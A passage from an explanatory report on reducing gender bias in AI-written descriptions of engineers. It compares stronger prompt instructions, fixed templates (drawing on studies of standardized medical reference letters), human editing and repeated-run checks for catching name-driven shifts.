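A stronger instruction, to describe everybody as decisive and independent, would probably narrow the gap in agentic language, but it would also make the engineers sound alike. The description of an engineer who is outstanding with clients would lose its most useful part, and the model might invent leadership that the profile doesn't mention. If backlash does affect readers, the identical text could reduce their goodwill toward Helen more than toward Peter. The audit of the texts would not detect this, so any instruction of this kind also needs the reader test.

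### A template that covers every skill

A template can require one sentence on each skill in a set order. As long as the model complies, its descriptions won't differ in which skills they cover or in what order. The model can still hedge, divide the credit or choose a purpose within each sentence.

American emergency medicine has used a standardised letter for trainee doctors since the 1990s, with detailed instructions and a narrative of at most 250 words. *The Standardized Letter of Evaluation Narrative* (Miller, McCarthy and colleagues, 2019) compared the letters of 822 applicants on 16 categories of words. Only two categories differed by gender. Women's letters had slightly more social words (23 against 21 per letter) and more ability words (2 against 1). The p-values were 0.02 and 0.04, so neither difference would remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for 16 tests.

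The result is compatible with a fixed format reducing bias, but the study had no ordinary letters for comparison, and many of its letters may have had several authors, which could also reduce bias. Miller and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Friedman and colleagues that did compare the two formats, using letters for ear, nose and throat specialists. It concluded that the standardised format reduced bias, although women were still called "team players" more often than men.

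The résumé summaries studied by Nghiem and colleagues suggest that a template for model-written descriptions would work least well for evaluative sentences. A template for describing engineers could leave these sentences out or require them to cite a fact. It would also need a rule for emphasis, such as opening with the achievement that has the largest measured result. Without one, a reader given eight equally emphasized sentences can't tell what the engineer does best.

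### Human editing

A human editor can restore an omitted skill, delete an invented one or change "helped to cut" back to "cut". For letter writers, Kaplan and colleagues mention published checklists for finding gendered wording, and *Decoding the Reference Letter* describes a workshop that teaches doctors to recognise and replace gendered adjectives. But such training targets adjectives, and Helen's paragraph contains hardly any.

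Ordinary editing seems unlikely to catch much. Participants in the Jennifer experiment accepted 73 per cent of the phrases offered for her and rarely edited them afterwards (an edit rate of 12 per cent). The students with the biased assistant saw nothing odd in its suggestions. An editor who reads only Helen's paragraph, like a rater during training, has nothing to compare it with. An editor given the source profile and a list of the facts the description omits could see the problem. Hiding the name would help keep the editor's own stereotypes from influencing the edits.

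Editing every description may cost too much. Nghiem and colleagues propose running each request twice under the same name and having a person review the unstable cases. In their data, this check would flag about a fifth of the cases and catch roughly three-quarters of those in which changing the name caused a large shift. It would miss a small, steady difference, such as a hedge that appears slightly more often in women's descriptions, because neither run would look unusual. The retest should therefore include both edited and unedited descriptions.
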